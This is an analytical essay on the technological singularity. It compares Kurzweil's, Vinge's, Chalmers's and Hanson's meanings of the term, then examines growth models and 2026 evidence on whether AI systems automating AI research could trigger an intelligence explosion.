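Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) defines the singularity as a future period when technology changes so quickly and deeply that it transforms human life irreversibly. Kurzweil estimated that the rate of progress doubles every decade, and that the twenty-first century would therefore produce about 20,000 years of progress at the year-2000 rate. Doubling every decade gives about 15,000 years, but the difference hardly matters to his argument.

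A bigger problem is that steady doubling has no natural starting point. Kurzweil writes that exponential growth becomes explosive after the "knee of the curve", but on an ordinary graph the position of the knee depends on the scale. If you extend the vertical axis to values a thousand times higher, the knee moves ten doublings to the right. We therefore can't use the shape of the curve to determine when the singularity will begin.

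In *A singularity q + a*, an interview-style summary of the book, Kurzweil (2005) calls human-level machine intelligence "just the precursor". He places the singularity later, when machines redesign themselves too quickly for people without enhanced brains to follow. This adds Good's feedback and some of Vinge's unpredictability to Kurzweil's own idea of accelerating change.

Yudkowsky argued in 2007 that these ideas conflict. Kurzweil extends his trend lines past the arrival of superhuman machines, which makes little sense if their arrival causes a sudden jump or makes the future impossible to predict. Kurzweil answers that we can reason about what comes after the singularity, as physicists reason about black holes without having been inside one. That is a fair reply to the claim that we can know nothing about it, but it doesn't justify precise trend lines.

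### Growth to infinity in a finite time

*Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a critical account of Kurzweil's forecasts, traces the name to mathematics. A function has a singularity where it breaks down, usually because it has shot off toward infinity. Sandberg gives a simple equation for how knowledge, *X*, might grow:

growth rate of *X* = *g* × *X*<sup>φ</sup>

Here *g* sets the pace and φ determines how much existing knowledge speeds up the discovery of more. If φ is 1, growth is exponential, so each doubling takes the same time and *X* stays finite. If φ is greater than 1, each doubling takes less time than the last, and *X* becomes infinite at a finite time.

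With φ = 2, a starting value of 1, and *g* = 0.25 per year, *X* reaches 2 after two years, 4 after three, 8 after three and a half, and infinity after four. Yudkowsky described the same pattern in 1996, supposing that computer speed doubles after every two years of work, as the workers experience it. Once the workers are computers, the first doubling takes two years, the second takes one, the third takes six months, and so on, for a total of four years.

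Chalmers points out that the laws of physics rule out a literal infinity, and Kurzweil says that growth will remain finite. Yudkowsky later marked his article as obsolete. Sandberg found few people, if any, who consider infinite progress plausible, and he complains that the name "singularity" leads critics to dismiss the other meanings as physically impossible too.

An equation like this can still describe growth for a while. In a model by the economist Michael Kremer, more people produce more inventions, and better technology feeds more people. The population then grows in proportion to its own square, which would make it infinite on a definite date. Real population growth departed from this kind of curve in the 1970s. An infinity in a model is better read as a sign that something has to change before the infinity is reached.

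### The rest of Sandberg's list

The other meanings on Sandberg's list include technology that helps to create better technology, the arrival of superintelligence by any route, a crisis brought on by growing complexity, and a shift to a new form of organisation, such as humanity merging into a super-organism. Another meaning is the moment when growth begins to slow, which is almost the reverse of Kurzweil's meaning.

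Sandberg sorts most uses of "technological singularity" into three groups: accelerating change, a limit on prediction, and an intelligence explosion that leads to superintelligence. People also disagree about whether a singularity would involve one machine or the whole economy, and whether it would take hours or centuries. Two people could therefore agree on what will happen and still disagree about whether to call it a singularity.

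### How Kurzweil arrived at 2045

Kurzweil's date comes mostly from hardware. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015) reconstructs his argument, which works out as follows:

| Step | Claim | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | In the early 2030s, $1,000 will buy 10<sup>17</sup> calculations per second. | Capacity |
| 2 | The world will spend $10<sup>12</sup> a year on computing, a billion times as much. The new computers will add 10<sup>26</sup> calculations per second each year. | Capacity |
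| 3 | All living human brains together also perform about 10<sup>26</sup>, or 10<sup>16</sup> each for ten billion people. | Capacity |
| 4 | By the mid-2040s, $1,000 will buy 10<sup>26</sup>. A year's new computers will add 10<sup>35</sup>, a billion times the capacity of all human brains. | Capacity |
| 5 | Machines will think better than brains, because they are more accurate and can always run at full capacity. | Intelligence |
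| 6 | Matching all human brains in the early 2030s will not be a profound enough change to count as a singularity, but exceeding them a billionfold will. | Definition |

The date depends on how fast the price of computing falls between steps 1 and 4. Going from 10<sup>17</sup> to 10<sup>26</sup> takes 30 doublings. If they all happen between 2032 and 2045, each takes about five months. In the interview, though, Kurzweil says the power of information technology doubles about every year and grows a billionfold in thirty years. At that rate, the singularity would come in the early 2060s. He expected the doublings to speed up, which the 2045 date requires.

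So far, hardware has fallen well behind Kurzweil's schedule. He expected $1,000 to buy 10<sup>16</sup> calculations per second by 2020. At the price of the V100, the data-centre chip used earlier to check Moravec's forecast, $1,000 bought about 10<sup>13</sup>, a thousandth as much, though gaming cards gave more computation per dollar. If the price of computation halves every 2.5 years, as Cotra assumed, 30 doublings in computation per dollar take 75 years.

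The argument about intelligence is weaker still. AI Impacts points out that machines can have some advantages over brains without being better overall. Hardware with a billion times the capacity of all human brains might also just run a billion times as many minds, none of them cleverer than a person. AI Impacts also asks why the singularity should come at a billion times the capacity of all human brains, when matching that capacity would surely disrupt society. Kurzweil seems to have picked a number large enough that nobody could doubt the effect.

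He argued that human-level software would come from brain scanning, which was improving exponentially. He thought it conservative to expect effective models of the whole human brain by the mid-2020s. Nobody has a good emulation of even a worm. But AI companies have made great progress by training programs on data, so human-level software could still arrive on his schedule without brain scanning.

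Kurzweil has kept the date of 2045 but now attaches a different event to it. His 2005 calculation was about the machines built in one year, whereas the publisher's description of his 2024 sequel, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, says that by 2045 people will connect their brains to AI and enhance their intelligence a millionfold.

### Chalmers's argument, premise by premise

Chalmers presents the intelligence explosion as a formal argument, which makes it easier to see what hardware contributes. He uses three levels. "AI" is at least as intelligent as an average human, and "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++" is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument is:

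1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. Therefore, there will be AI++ before too long.

"Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades. Each claim assumes that nothing prevents intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems. A war could prevent this, or people might decide not to build such machines.

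**From nothing to AI.** Chalmers gives two main reasons to expect human-level machines. The brain is a biological machine that engineers could eventually emulate, and evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people should be able to do it faster. Emulating a brain would take a great deal of hardware, but Chalmers thought software was the biggest bottleneck and hardware trends were a poor guide to dates. In 2010 he said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, but gave it a better than even chance by 2100.

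**From AI to AI+.** The second premise holds if the method that produced AI is "extendible", meaning that people can easily improve it to make something more intelligent. Chalmers thinks machine learning is probably extendible, because engineers could improve the learning algorithm or train for longer. Biological reproduction isn't, because parents can't have more intelligent children by getting better at conceiving them. Brain emulation isn't extendible on its own either, because once a copy works as well as the original brain, making it more exact won't make it more intelligent.

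More hardware could help emulations find a better method. Chalmers suggests running them faster or in large clusters, and he also mentions a "population explosion", in which the number of artificial AI researchers grows rapidly. A machine could also work all 168 hours of the week, as much as about four people who each work 40. A thousand copies of a good researcher, each running ten times as fast as a person and never stopping, would do the work of about 42,000 people.

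None of this makes any copy an AI+, because Chalmers doesn't count extra speed as extra intelligence. But it could bring AI+ sooner, if more research can solve the problem of building one.

**From AI+ to AI++.** This step is Good's feedback. It depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence leads to at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation is 10% more intelligent than the last, intelligence grows a hundredfold in 49 generations. If the gains halve each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5%, the total increase never exceeds about 21%. Hardware mainly supports the claim that AI++ would come "soon after" AI+, since faster machines would complete each generation sooner.

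The argument also assumes that intelligence is one measurable thing, which the uneven abilities of current AI make doubtful, but Chalmers shows that it doesn't need this assumption. It needs only an ability, such as programming, that helps a machine create successors with more of that ability, and a link between that ability and others we care about. The process can therefore start before a machine reaches the human level in everything. If the link is weak, though, the result could be machines that are extremely good at programming but not much better at anything else.

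### Hanson's economy of copied minds

In *The Age of Em* (2016), the economist Robin Hanson describes a future in which companies scan human brains and run emulations of them, called "ems", as workers. An em thinks like the person whose brain was scanned. Nobody has to understand intelligence or design a better mind, so the change doesn't depend on the feedback Good described.

The world would still change enormously. Raising and educating a worker takes about twenty years, but creating another em would take only as long as copying a file, provided there is hardware to run it. The supply of skilled labour would then depend on how fast factories could build computers, and competition between copies would push wages down towards the cost of running one. Sandberg similarly concludes from economic growth models that extremely rapid growth becomes likely if minds can be copied, whether they are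 emulations or other AI.

Hardware matters more here than in any of the other accounts, because the number of workers depends directly on what each one costs to run. The training cluster described earlier could run almost 50,000 human-level programs at Carlsmith's figure, but only about 170 emulations with five-compartment neurons, even if their synapses updated only on spikes. With fixed time steps, it could run three or four. These numbers assume peak speed and enough memory, so the real ones would be lower, and for now an emulation would cost far more than the person it replaced.

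Hanson's world would fit Kurzweil's definition if change came quickly enough, but it fits Vinge's less well. The ems might be weakly superhuman if they ran fast, but Hanson spends a whole book predicting how they would live and work, mostly from ordinary economics, so he doesn't think our models stop working at that point.

### A mouse-level machine and a human-level machine

A hypothetical neuromorphic computer controls a small robot and does everything a mouse can do. A second, also hypothetical, does everything an ordinary person can, including learning a profession.

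The mouse-level machine would be a great achievement in robotics. It could find its way around a strange house, learn from its mistakes, and avoid danger. But a mouse can't design a chip, and extra hardware wouldn't change that. At the speed of BrainScaleS, the machine would live through 10,000 mouse-years in a year, but as Vinge argued about a dog's mind, running faster wouldn't give it human insight. A million copies would each have only the abilities of a mouse. Engineers might learn from the machine how to build a better one, but they would do the designing.

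The human-level machine could train as a chip engineer. If it used 2 megawatts, like the scaled-up Darwin Monkey, its electricity would cost $200 an hour at ten cents per kilowatt-hour. One more engineer would make little difference to an industry that already employs many, but a million cheap ones would make a significant difference.

| Meaning of "singularity" | Mouse-level machine | Human-level machine |
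|---|---|---|
| Good, 1965: a machine far beyond any person designs better machines | No | No |
| Good, 1959: a machine is good enough to design a better one | No | Probably, once it has learned engineering |
| Vinge: greater than human intelligence makes the future unpredictable | No, however fast it runs | Not at human speed; only weakly if it runs much faster |
| Kurzweil: change is too fast for unenhanced people to follow | No | Not by itself; he calls this level a precursor |
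| Chalmers: intelligence grows from each generation of machines to the next | No | It would fulfil only the first premise |
| Mathematics: a quantity becomes infinite | No | No |
| Very rapid growth from copied workers, as in Hanson's account | No | Yes, if copies are cheap and plentiful |

Hardware alone could satisfy the last of these meanings by turning one human-level machine into a large, fast workforce. The others require a machine to be better than people, or to make successors that are. More computing power might help produce such a machine, but would not by itself satisfy those meanings.

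### The dispute over the name

People who would call human-level machines a singularity can argue that no machine will stay at that level for long. Sandberg quotes Vinge's answer to whether computers will ever be as smart as humans: probably "Yes, but only briefly". A program that reasons as well as a person might already calculate faster and share what it learns instantly with its copies. This argument seems persuasive for AI systems on ordinary chips, which already work faster than people at many tasks, but it is much less persuasive for a brain emulation that takes two minutes to simulate a second.

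Several leaders of technology companies now say the singularity has begun. In January 2025 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, posted that we were "near the singularity; unclear which side". That June he argued in his essay *The Gentle Singularity* that AI had passed the event horizon and that "the takeoff has commenced". In July 2026 he said "we are now in the singularity", and Elon Musk made a similar claim the same month. In August Patrick and John Collison, who founded the payments company Stripe, said it had begun on January 1, 2026. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told the International Monetary Fund in October that it had begun that year. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was a little more cautious and said humanity was "in the foothills of the singularity".

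Most of these people run or help to run AI companies, which benefit if investors and governments believe the claim. They also seem to use the term more loosely than the original authors did. Altman described the transition as part of "one crazy exponential" with no decisive tipping point. That resembles Kurzweil's smooth curve, though Kurzweil put the singularity itself in 2045. Altman's description is hard to reconcile with Vinge's point at which all our models fail. And if there is no tipping point, it's unclear why January 1, 2026 is a better starting date than any other day.

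Others expect large changes but no singular event. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus expects major advances to come as a slow increase in reliability and usefulness. Jeff Hawkins, an engineer who works on theories of the brain, thinks self-improving machines would run into limits on how big and fast computers can be. He said they would only get us to the same place a bit sooner, and "there would be no singularity". Marcus and Hawkins disagree with Altman less than their wording suggests, because he also describes a gradual process. They disagree with Vinge about what will happen as well as what to call it.

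A third group objects to the word "singularity". The computer scientist Grady Booch calls it imprecise and full of "emotional and historic baggage", which he thinks makes rational discussion difficult. Sandberg reports that some critics want to drop it. But Chalmers keeps it for Good's intelligence explosion, because he thinks the process would be similar enough to a mathematical singularity for the name to be "not altogether inappropriate".

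The comparison with black holes adds to the confusion because it mixes up the singularity, which is at the centre of a black hole, with the event horizon, the boundary beyond which nothing can return. Vinge's limit on prediction is more like the horizon, since it concerns what we can see from outside. Someone falling into a very large black hole would notice nothing special at the horizon, so Altman's idea of crossing an event horizon gently fits the physics. By the same analogy, people living through the transition would have no obvious way to tell that they had crossed it.

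## Whether human-level machines would speed up their own improvement

An intelligence explosion takes more than machines that improve machines. Each improvement also has to bring the next one sooner, even though research usually gets harder as the easy discoveries run out. The simplest model of this contest is Sandberg's equation for the growth of knowledge, with the exponent now called *p*:

rate of improvement = *k* × *A*<sup>*p*</sup>

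*A* is the machines' capability, *k* sets the pace, and *p* measures how strongly greater capability speeds up research. Doubling *A* multiplies the rate by 2<sup>*p*</sup>, but the next doubling has twice as much ground to cover, so it takes 2<sup>1−*p*</sup> times as long as the last one. If the first doubling takes a year:

| *p* | Length of each doubling, compared with the last | Tenth doubling | Thousandfold gain | Billionfold gain |
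|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.87 times | 3.4 months | 5.8 years | 7.6 years |
| 1 | The same | 1 year | 10 years | 30 years |
| 0.8 | 1.15 times | 3.5 years | 20 years | 420 years |

At *p* = 1.2, infinitely many doublings take a total of 1 ÷ (1 − 0.87) ≈ 7.7 years, at which point capability becomes infinite. At *p* = 1, capability grows exponentially. At *p* = 0.8, it keeps growing, but by a smaller percentage each year.

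These futures look similar at first. Three doublings take 2.6 years at *p* = 1.2 and 3.5 years at *p* = 0.8, and existing measures of AI capability are probably too noisy for anyone to tell the two apart with much confidence.

### Where *p* comes from

The philosopher Toby Ord relates *p* to a standard economic model of research. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, starts from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

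rate of improvement = *δ* × *L*<sup>*λ*</sup> × *A*<sup>1−*β*</sup>

*L* is the number of researchers and *δ* is the productivity of each. The exponent *λ* allows for duplicated work. If *λ* is 0.6, doubling the number of researchers makes progress only about 1.5 times as fast. The exponent *β* measures how much harder it gets to find new ideas. With a fixed number of human researchers, *p* is 1 − *β*, which is less than 1, so progress slows.

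Now suppose AI programs can do research as well as people, and let *A* stand for their efficiency, so that doubling *A* lets the same chips run twice as many of them. The number of researchers becomes *C* × *A*, where *C* is the amount of computing power. Putting that in place of *L* gives:

rate of improvement = *δ* × *C*<sup>*λ*</sup> × *A*<sup>1+*λ*−*β*</sup>

So *p* is now 1 + *λ* − *β*, and it exceeds 1 if *λ* is larger than *β*, meaning that the extra researchers contribute more than the harder problems take away. With *λ* = 0.6 and *β* = 0.4, *p* is 1.2. If the two values are swapped, *p* is 0.8.

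Ord points out that this is an explosion of labour, not of intelligence, because the company gets more researchers but no cleverer ones. He considers it a lower bound, since the machines could also work on making their successors smarter. But the model also assumes AI can do the whole job. If some of the work still requires people, the number of people won't grow with *A*.

### Why the growth has to stop

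Growth could not really become infinite as it does in the model, because there is a limit to how much computation chips can do with a given amount of energy, and every program needs some computation to do a task. As Ord notes, growth could also stall well short of those limits, because the best possible neural network may not be the best kind of AI, or because the machines run out of data to learn from.

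Growth is also limited by what Ord calls the generation time, which is the time it takes to go once around the feedback loop. He proves that capability can't become infinite in a finite time unless the generation time shrinks towards zero fast enough. The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described such a case in 1985, in which the time computer speed takes to double halves with each doubling, as in Yudkowsky's later example.

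Moravec later showed that even with much slower progress, infinitely many generations of machines could fit into a finite time. Suppose the first generation takes two years. If the *n*th generation works *n*<sup>2</sup> times as fast as the first, all the generations together take about 3.3 years. If it works only *n* times as fast, the total time grows without limit, and the first hundred generations take about ten years.

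The time between generations can't shrink to nothing, because chip factories and training runs need some minimum time. Ord thinks growth could plausibly accelerate while machines take over the research, settle into a faster but steady exponential, and then level off. This could still be alarming. If machines made research ten times faster, with no further acceleration, the world would get a decade's worth of AI progress every year.

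### The case for strong feedback

In the best-known argument for strong feedback, the supply of chips doesn't grow. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, imagine that AI takes over all AI research. Better algorithms then let the same chips run more or better AI researchers, who find still better algorithms. They argue that this loop could overcome diminishing returns, based on how fast research effort has improved AI algorithms in the past. How far it would go depends on the initial speed-up from automation, the returns to further research, and how far software still is from its limits. These are the main quantities that Davidson and Houlden estimate in a follow-up.

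In September 2026 Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Anthropic's Jack Clark and others made a similar case in GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* They note that only thousands of people work on the most advanced AI, while copies of an automated researcher could add the equivalent of millions more.

Dong's Chinese news report *“AI教父”Hinton首篇RSI论文* gives some of the numbers behind this. The estimate of millions assumes that a top AI researcher would need about as much computing power to run as a current model. If each one needed as much as Carlsmith estimates for the brain, the 2026 training cluster described earlier could run only about 50,000, though a company may own several such clusters.

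Dong also reports that Hinton and his co-authors cite estimates of about 1.2 to 1.9 for *r*, the returns to research, in three areas of AI. Progress accelerates if *r* is above 1. In Jones's model *r* corresponds to *λ* ÷ *β*, so the example with *p* = 1.2 has an *r* of 1.5, near the middle of that range. If AI research were fully automated and returns like these continued, the pace of progress could rise tenfold in about a year and a half, so that a year of today's progress would take about five weeks.

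With *p* = 1.2, a tenfold rise in pace takes about seven times as long as the first doubling. For that rise to happen within 18 months, the first doubling has to take less than three months, but AI algorithms now take seven or eight months to double in efficiency. So with these values, automation would have to make research about three times as fast before the feedback added anything.

### When ideas get harder to find

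Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and the computer scientist Mark Greaves raised an early objection in *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011), which they called the "complexity brake": the more deeply scientists understand a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need to go further. They were thinking mainly of the brain, which they believed people would have to understand in great detail before building a machine with human abilities. Kurzweil replied that the brain's basic design must be fairly compact, because it fits in the genome.

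AI companies have since avoided much of this problem by training systems without understanding the brain, or even the systems themselves. But Allen and Greaves's point could still apply to AI research. A field with more methods and larger systems takes longer to master, which would raise *β*.

In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad argues that an intelligence explosion needs growth to accelerate for a long time, but research in most fields becomes less productive as people use up the easy ideas. Consistent with this, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) report in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that steady progress in fields from agriculture to semiconductors has required ever more research effort.

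Eth and Davidson can answer that those industries had to hire and train people, while AI progress could multiply AI researchers directly. Their argument already allows for diminishing returns, because *r* falls as ideas get harder to find. But the estimates of *r* come from years when companies were also buying far more computing power. If some of the gains came from that computing power, the estimates overstate the effect of research effort. A few years of data also can't show that returns will last through dozens of further doublings, which is Thorstad's main concern.

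Whether progress shows diminishing returns can depend on how you measure it. Chess programs' Elo ratings have climbed steadily, so some papers call their progress merely linear. Ord points out that Elo is a logarithmic scale. Each additional 400 points multiplies a player's odds of winning by ten, so the same progress is exponential when measured in odds.

### Waiting for experiments and chips

AI systems that do research would need computers to test their ideas as well as to think, and a million new ones would have to share the same chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its research computing in 2024 for experiments and other work that did not directly produce a released model, and the other 10% for final training runs.

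Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms have also reduced the computing each experiment needs, so a fixed stock of chips could run more of them. They argue that training runs, which now take months, could get shorter for a similar reason. Whether that is enough depends on how well extra thought can replace extra experiments. Cunningham and colleagues describe one attempt to measure this, which was inconclusive.

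Uneven automation could stop progress even sooner. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half the computation, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process a hundred times as efficient cuts the total computation to 50.5% of what it was, which makes training just under twice as efficient. Even an unlimited improvement to that process would only double the efficiency of training. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect "growth spurts" that may fade unless AI learns to help with whatever is holding progress back.

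Some algorithmic advances also help mostly in very large training runs. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme model in which capability equals training compute multiplied by the smaller of compute and algorithmic efficiency. With 100 units of compute, raising efficiency from 10 to 100 raises capability from 1,000 to 10,000, but raising it further has no effect without more compute. However, they suggest that researchers may have found algorithms suited to bigger computers because they kept getting bigger computers, and might look for other kinds if the supply of compute were fixed.

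Making better chips is the slowest part of the loop. According to Ord, it takes decades to design a successor to the most advanced current method of printing circuits. Building more of the existing chips is faster. According to World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, the world's stock of AI computing power has doubled every seven months since 2022. But this growth comes from investment, which can't outgrow the economy indefinitely unless AI makes the economy grow faster. Local opposition also led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

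### Nordhaus's economic tests

If AI starts to contribute to economic growth, the effect should show up in national statistics. The economist William Nordhaus looked for it in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, a 2015 working paper. In his model, a singularity is possible if computing can replace labour and other inputs easily enough. In that case, as computing gets cheaper, a growing share of income should go to the owners of capital, and productivity growth should accelerate. Capital's share had risen a little, but productivity growth had not accelerated. Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was not near, and kept that conclusion in the version he published in 2021.

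Those data predate the current AI boom, but more recent evidence is similar. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years.

Nordhaus's tests are a good way to tell whether the whole economy is close to a singularity, but they would be slow to detect one that began inside AI companies. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish "narrow" abilities, which help to improve algorithms, from "broad" ones, which are useful across the economy. Narrow abilities could advance very quickly for a while with little effect on GDP. Progress in them might also never spread much further, particularly to work whose quality is hard to check automatically.

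### How much AI speeds up AI research now

Most of the evidence from inside AI companies is about how much work AI does. *RSI Is the New AGI*, an article about the debate, reports that Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of the company's code, up from less than 5% before it released a preview of its coding agent in February 2025. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes staff going from copying short snippets out of chatbots to using agents that write entire files. The amount of code each engineer adds per day has risen about eightfold since 2024, but that doesn't show that discoveries have increased at the same rate.

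Anthropic's figures on research are more informative. According to GovAI, Anthropic reported that in August 2026 AI systems completed 26% of its AI research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. These figures are based on ratings by Anthropic's own models, so they need an independent check.

A rise from 1% to 26% in five months is very fast, but automating 26% of the work speeds up research only modestly. If Claude did its share instantly and people took as long as before over the other 74%, research would go 1 ÷ 0.74 ≈ 1.35 times as fast. At 90%, it would go ten times as fast, so most of the acceleration would come from automating the last part of the work. This calculation leaves out any help Claude gives people with their share, and any extra work the company wouldn't do without Claude.

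In September OpenAI said it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that completes well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct it and set the priorities. OpenAI reported that more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed human intervention. The system gives researchers impressive help, but it does not run its own research programme.

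OpenAI's researchers seem to find AI's help worth paying for. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, reproduced a company chart in which the median researcher's daily AI spending rose from almost nothing in February to about $150 in June and $600 in late August.

An independent test by METR, described in The Decoder, gave a more modest result. It used the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Contributors had made training 33 times as fast in 82 steps. METR estimated that each 1% gain took a person about 16 hours and cost about $2,500, though it called its estimate very uncertain. It then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve a version that people had already optimised heavily, and the models made only small contributions.

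*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares AI agents to robots that help with an apple harvest. Robots that can reach only the low fruit may gather it very quickly and then add little. To keep contributing, the agents have to get better at finding difficult improvements, not just cheaper to run.

### Is the loop strong enough yet?

Cunningham and colleagues have made the most direct attempt to answer this. They ask whether progress in AI would keep accelerating if the number of people and the amount of computing power stopped growing, and multiply three quantities:

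- **The return to research.** Algorithms and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, so a given percentage increase in effort brings about the same percentage increase in efficiency. The value is 1.
- **The effect of better algorithms on capability.** Cunningham and colleagues use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. A 1% gain in efficiency adds about 0.065 points, which gives a value of 6.5 in their units.
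- **The effect of capability on research.** This is the proportional increase in research effort that one more point on the index brings. Nobody has measured it well.

The loop sustains itself if the product is greater than 1, so each point has to raise research productivity by more than 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so it would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive than Opus 4.7 did.

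For comparison, Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than the model Anthropic released in February 2025, when the benefit of AI to programmers was unclear. In 2026 Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude made them four times as productive, a gain of about 9% per point (4<sup>1/16</sup> ≈ 1.09). Reaching the threshold would have taken a ninefold gain over those 16 points. Cunningham and colleagues think the staff's estimate is probably too high. If the true gain was twofold, it was about 4% per point.

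Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop isn't yet self-sustaining but is getting stronger. That conclusion is sensitive to the estimates used. They also list an estimate that algorithms improve tenfold a year instead of threefold. With no other change, that would raise the return to research to about 2.1 and lower the threshold to 7% per point, below the 9% that the staff's estimate implies. On the other hand, OpenAI says the share of its research computing used to run coding models grew a hundredfold in six months. If research effort is growing much faster than Cunningham and colleagues assume, the threshold rises again. In a METR (2026) note, two of the paper's co-authors call the calibration very loose and say they can't rule out a long, rapid acceleration.

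Hinton, Bengio and their co-authors find the preliminary evidence more worrying. But according to the Greek news site InfoCom, which cites Axios, they acknowledge that limited hardware, incomplete automation or diminishing returns could slow or prevent an explosion. In a METR study from August 2025, the median expert gave a 20% chance that the growth rate of effective compute would triple by 2029, and the median superforecaster (someone with a strong record of past predictions) gave 8%. Both forecasts predate the large changes inside AI companies in 2026.

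### What brain-scale hardware would add

In Ord's version of Jones's model, computing power appears only in the factor *C*<sup>*λ*</sup>. Cheaper or more efficient chips raise *C*, which speeds up progress but leaves *p* unchanged. Similarly, in the basic model of *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), higher baseline research productivity speeds up progress without changing whether improvements amplify one another.

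Better hardware can still bring many years of progress forward, even though it doesn't turn slowing growth into an explosion. If chips become a hundred times as efficient, research goes 16 times as fast with *λ* = 0.6 and *p* = 1.2, and the time to infinity falls from 7.7 years to six months. With *λ* = 0.4 and *p* = 0.8, research goes about six times as fast, so a billionfold gain takes 67 years instead of 420.

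If the machines also kept improving their hardware, so that each doubling of *A* led to *s* doublings of computing power *C*, *p* would become 1 + *λ* − *β* + *λs*. In the case with *p* = 0.8, *s* = 0.5 would raise *p* to 1, and a larger *s* would raise it further. The extra computing power could come from better chip designs or from AI revenue that pays for more chips. Either would take much longer than a change to software, so the model's assumption that *C* grows with *A* without delay is optimistic.

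The gain would also depend on what the new chips could run. If a human-level machine used 20 watts, like a brain, instead of the scaled-up Darwin Monkey's 2 megawatts, a company could run 100,000 times as many on the same power. With *λ* = 0.6, that much extra labour would make research a thousand times as fast if research consisted only of thinking. But training today's AI models relies on dense arithmetic, which suits GPUs better than neuromorphic chips. If experiments on GPUs take up half of the research time and get no faster, making the thinking a thousand times as fast would only double the pace of research.
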